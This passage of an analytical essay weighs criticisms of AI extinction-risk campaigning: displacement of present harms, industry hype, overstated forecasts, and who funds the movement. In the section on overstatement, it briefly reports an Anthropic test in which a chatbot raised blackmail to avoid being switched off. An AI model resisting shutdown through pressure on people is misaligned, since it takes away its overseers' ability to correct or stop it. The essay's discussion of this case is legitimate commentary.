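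Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines changed the ratings as follows:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
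| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the adjustment a few would probably have looked significant by chance. Only one result in the table supports the charge. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, and the result just missed significance. The larger third study didn't find this effect. Judging by the unadjusted p-value, its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely. People in that study also rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones.

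This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. But participants could rate every danger highly, whereas editors have limited space and must choose which dangers to cover. Participants also answered straight after reading, so the experiments can't show the effects of years of coverage. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but considers the question open for funding, expertise and regulation.

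News coverage gives the charge little support, at least until late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of them, compared with 50.6% for harms to society such as job losses and deception, and 32.9% for legal harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. The AI model that sorted the harms put about 15% of a test sample in a plainly wrong category, but errors of that size wouldn't reverse a gap this wide. But the articles end in October 2024, almost two years before Coxon's resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people then learned within a week that AI researchers debate the odds of extinction.

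Legislators have also kept working on present harms. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 new state AI laws that year, up from 99 in 2024. Sixty-seven of them concerned deepfakes, while California and New York passed laws on the safety of frontier models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states enacted more than 100 further AI laws in the first half of 2026. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 34 states, and a third frontier safety law, in Illinois. These counts give equal weight to narrow deepfake laws and broad safety laws, but they show that legislators found time for both.

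The best example of displacement is the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The British government defended this by saying that other international bodies and national governments were already handling problems such as bias and misinformation.

Funders have also continued to support work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The MacArthur Foundation has since announced that ten foundations have committed $500 million over five years to a programme on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The programme's first joint grants came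 to $18 million. The debate about extinction might have reduced these sums or helped to increase them.

Campaigners spend some of their own money publicising present harms. The Future of Life Institute said it could spend up to $8 million on a campaign in five states. The announcement by Hardin (2026), *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, is about jobs, privacy and children. It quotes the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after using a chatbot, and doesn't mention extinction.

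Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, describes a less direct kind of crowding out. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, 2026) that money pouring into rival camps has led policymakers to treat AI safety as a side to join or oppose, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Counts of articles, laws and grants can't test this, because a legislator who is tired of the quarrel may do less.

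### Hype

The second charge is that customers and investors take a warning that a product could end civilisation as a sign of how powerful it is. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. Tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI executives, he argues, draw attention to harms that haven't happened yet. He says this leads regulators to neglect discrimination and deepfakes, and to believe that only the companies can control what they have built. As evidence, he points out that executives who signed the 2023 pause letter didn't pause, and that Ursula von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary rules moments after repeating the warning of extinction.

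But this shows only that the warnings were convenient for the companies. Six months after von der Leyen's speech, the European Parliament approved the AI Act, which regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing. If the warnings were meant to prevent such rules, they failed. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement is less likely than executives noticing that the message worked. The charge also fits companies much better than campaigners such as PauseAI, which sells no AI models and wants governments to halt the work of the companies that do.

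A sincere warning can still help a company. When Anthropic staff warned of extinction in September 2026, shortly before the company was due to go public, investors were largely unworried. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) explains that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy more of it to defend themselves. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the attention was "what you want" when courting investors. Others feared that the White House might respond by taking a share of the company. These are analysts' opinions, but they make the charge that warnings benefit the companies more plausible, despite the companies' denials.

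Anthropic has since gone public, which makes a better test possible. An economist could check whether its shares did better or worse than similar companies' shares on days when prominent people issued warnings, leaving out days with a new model or a security breach. If Anthropic's shares regularly did better, investors would be treating the warnings as good news, whatever the speakers intended.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees a real risk that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Evaluators can check for this by seeing whether a speaker asks for something that would hurt a company, such as outside inspectors with the power to stop a release, or only for more people to take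 AI seriously.

### Overstatement and failed forecasts

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, accuses campaigners of stating guesses as facts. Techdirt's *2023* quotes Max Tegmark as saying, "There won't be any humans on the planet in the not-too-distant future." Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, said he didn't expect people to survive the century and wasn't sure about the decade. Leahy was describing his own expectation. Tegmark's quoted sentence states the prediction without qualification, though a short quotation can leave out a condition the speaker gave.

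Stronger claims draw more viewers to online videos. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told a gathering of creators that one of his videos did poorly at first. It covered a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised blackmail as a way to stay switched on. Spartz found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis, but it gave a detail of an artificial test far more prominence than the researchers had.

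Numerical estimates can also mislead. People who hear that a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% or 20% may assume that someone calculated it the way an engineer calculates the chance that a bridge will fail. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and other specialists give estimates hundreds of times lower. This matters because newcomers in the Harvard audience became much surer of their estimates within an hour.

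Critics also overstate their case. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) called the extinction debate "speculative ideology" because none of the preconditions for extinction, including strategic misbehaviour by AI, had appeared, though it allowed that progress might speed up after 2025. The Hugging Face incident the following summer counts against one of the paper's main reasons for doubt, but it doesn't make extinction likely.

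Campaigners may lose trust if a forecast proves wrong, but they can't gain it from a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to give them credit. Even honest estimates can look like false alarms. Someone who gives ten unrelated disasters a 10% chance each should expect nine not to happen, and an audience that remembers those nine may ignore the tenth warning.

Weather warnings provide some evidence that false alarms do damage. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The likely reason is that people had stopped taking shelter. But residents get many tornado warnings and soon learn whether each was right. A forecast about AI may take decades to fail, and by then the public may have forgotten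 who made it. Nobody seems to have measured trust in AI campaigners before and after one of their forecasts failed.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers and found that frightening messages had a modest persuasive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (0.29 standard deviations on average). The messages worked better when they told people what to do, and when the action was needed only once, such as getting a vaccination. Most of this research is about health, where people can act to protect themselves. Signing a petition doesn't protect the signer from human extinction, so fear may be less persuasive in AI campaigns, or may make people feel helpless.

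Fear could also contribute to violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, industry figures blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". They included Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who has helped to organise political spending against regulation. An online account in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though that doesn't show that the book caused the attack. Still, a speaker who tells thousands of people that a few companies may kill them all has good reason to condemn violence in the same talk.

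### Who pays

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on work by Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion for studying or reducing existential risk to a small circle of donors. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After a September march in San Francisco, Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, made a similar charge on a conservative blog. Suspicion isn't confined to the right, since the left-leaning site Talking Points Memo has asked *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*

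The largest figure in circulation is misleading. A report from the Bull Moose Project said a network around Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving, had spent $5.9 billion, and the New York Post presented this as spending by "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a technology blog post, calls the coverage deceptive. The Bull Moose report puts donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the total. Coefficient Giving also funds other causes, such as global health. Even Weiss-Blatt's figure of $1 billion includes technical research, so it is far more than donors have spent on persuading the public.

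Campaigns have clearly reached a larger audience by paying for it. ControlAI's own channel got about 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and a fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Donors also pay for journalism. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Tarbell Center, which is close to the AI safety movement, will fund coverage of AI until the end of 2027.

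These donors paid to publicise existential risk, yet the Seismic Foundation found that people worried less about it than about job losses and damage to relationships. Much of the anger in 2026 was about data centres. The donors may have made some people more afraid of extinction, but they can hardly have created the wider distrust of AI.

Opponents of AI regulation have wealthy donors too. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual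 donors had spent $48 million on the same elections. So advocates of regulation outspent their best-known opponent, though this comparison leaves out other industry super PACs and the companies' own lobbying.

Much of the money on both sides comes from people in the AI industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC network that favours tighter AI rules than its rival, Leading the Future. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores in a congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, so the Public First side presumably spent about $13 million. Bores lost, which suggests that heavy spending does not always win elections,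 even when it favours regulation.

The industry's side also pays people to influence opinion less openly. The newsletter Obsolete quotes a WIRED report that marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The client was Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future.

The donors behind the safety movement may also have a conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of their wealth depends on AI. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of the companies will then depend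 on their value. A halt to AI development would make such donors poorer, which counts against the idea that they promote fear for profit. But it could also make the groups they fund hesitate to demand a halt.

Shared funding affects how much weight legislators should give to endorsements, though it doesn't make an argument wrong. If five organisations support a proposal and the same foundation funds four of them, the proposal has less independent support than if each had a different funder.

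### What organisers can do about it

Organisers could answer the charge of overstatement by giving the other side a proper hearing, as Harvard did when Kestin questioned Soares. This need not make a talk less persuasive. O'Keefe (1999), in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, combined earlier studies and found that messages which raised and answered objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that only mentioned objections were less persuasive. Letting a sceptic reply may therefore reduce agreement with the speaker, but it tests the argument more fairly.

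Speakers can also say how uncertain they are, preferably with numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague statements that a figure was uncertain reduced it more. The study tested facts such as unemployment figures, so the result might not hold for forecasts of extinction. A speaker could say, "My estimate is 10%, some specialists say less than 1%, and nobody can check either figure yet." Making some forecasts about the next year or two also helps, because speakers who admit which of those failed give the audience a reason to trust their other forecasts.

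Disclosing who paid for an event is the practice most likely to reduce the audience's agreement with its message. In advertising, audiences usually think less of a brand once they learn it paid for the content. But people who find out later that an AI company's investors funded a talk may feel deceived. Organisers can name their main funders on the invitation, along with any stake those funders have in AI companies.

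One experiment could test all three practices. Organisers would record eight versions of a talk, covering every combination of one-sided or two-sided, with or without stated uncertainty, and with or without a funding disclosure. They would then assign viewers to versions at random. Because half of the viewers would see each practice, about 3,100 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 50% to 45% caused by any one of them, provided the practices don't strengthen or weaken each other's effects. A few months later, after disclosing the talk's funding to every viewer, organisers would survey them again to see whether the versions that persuaded the most people at first also kept their trust.
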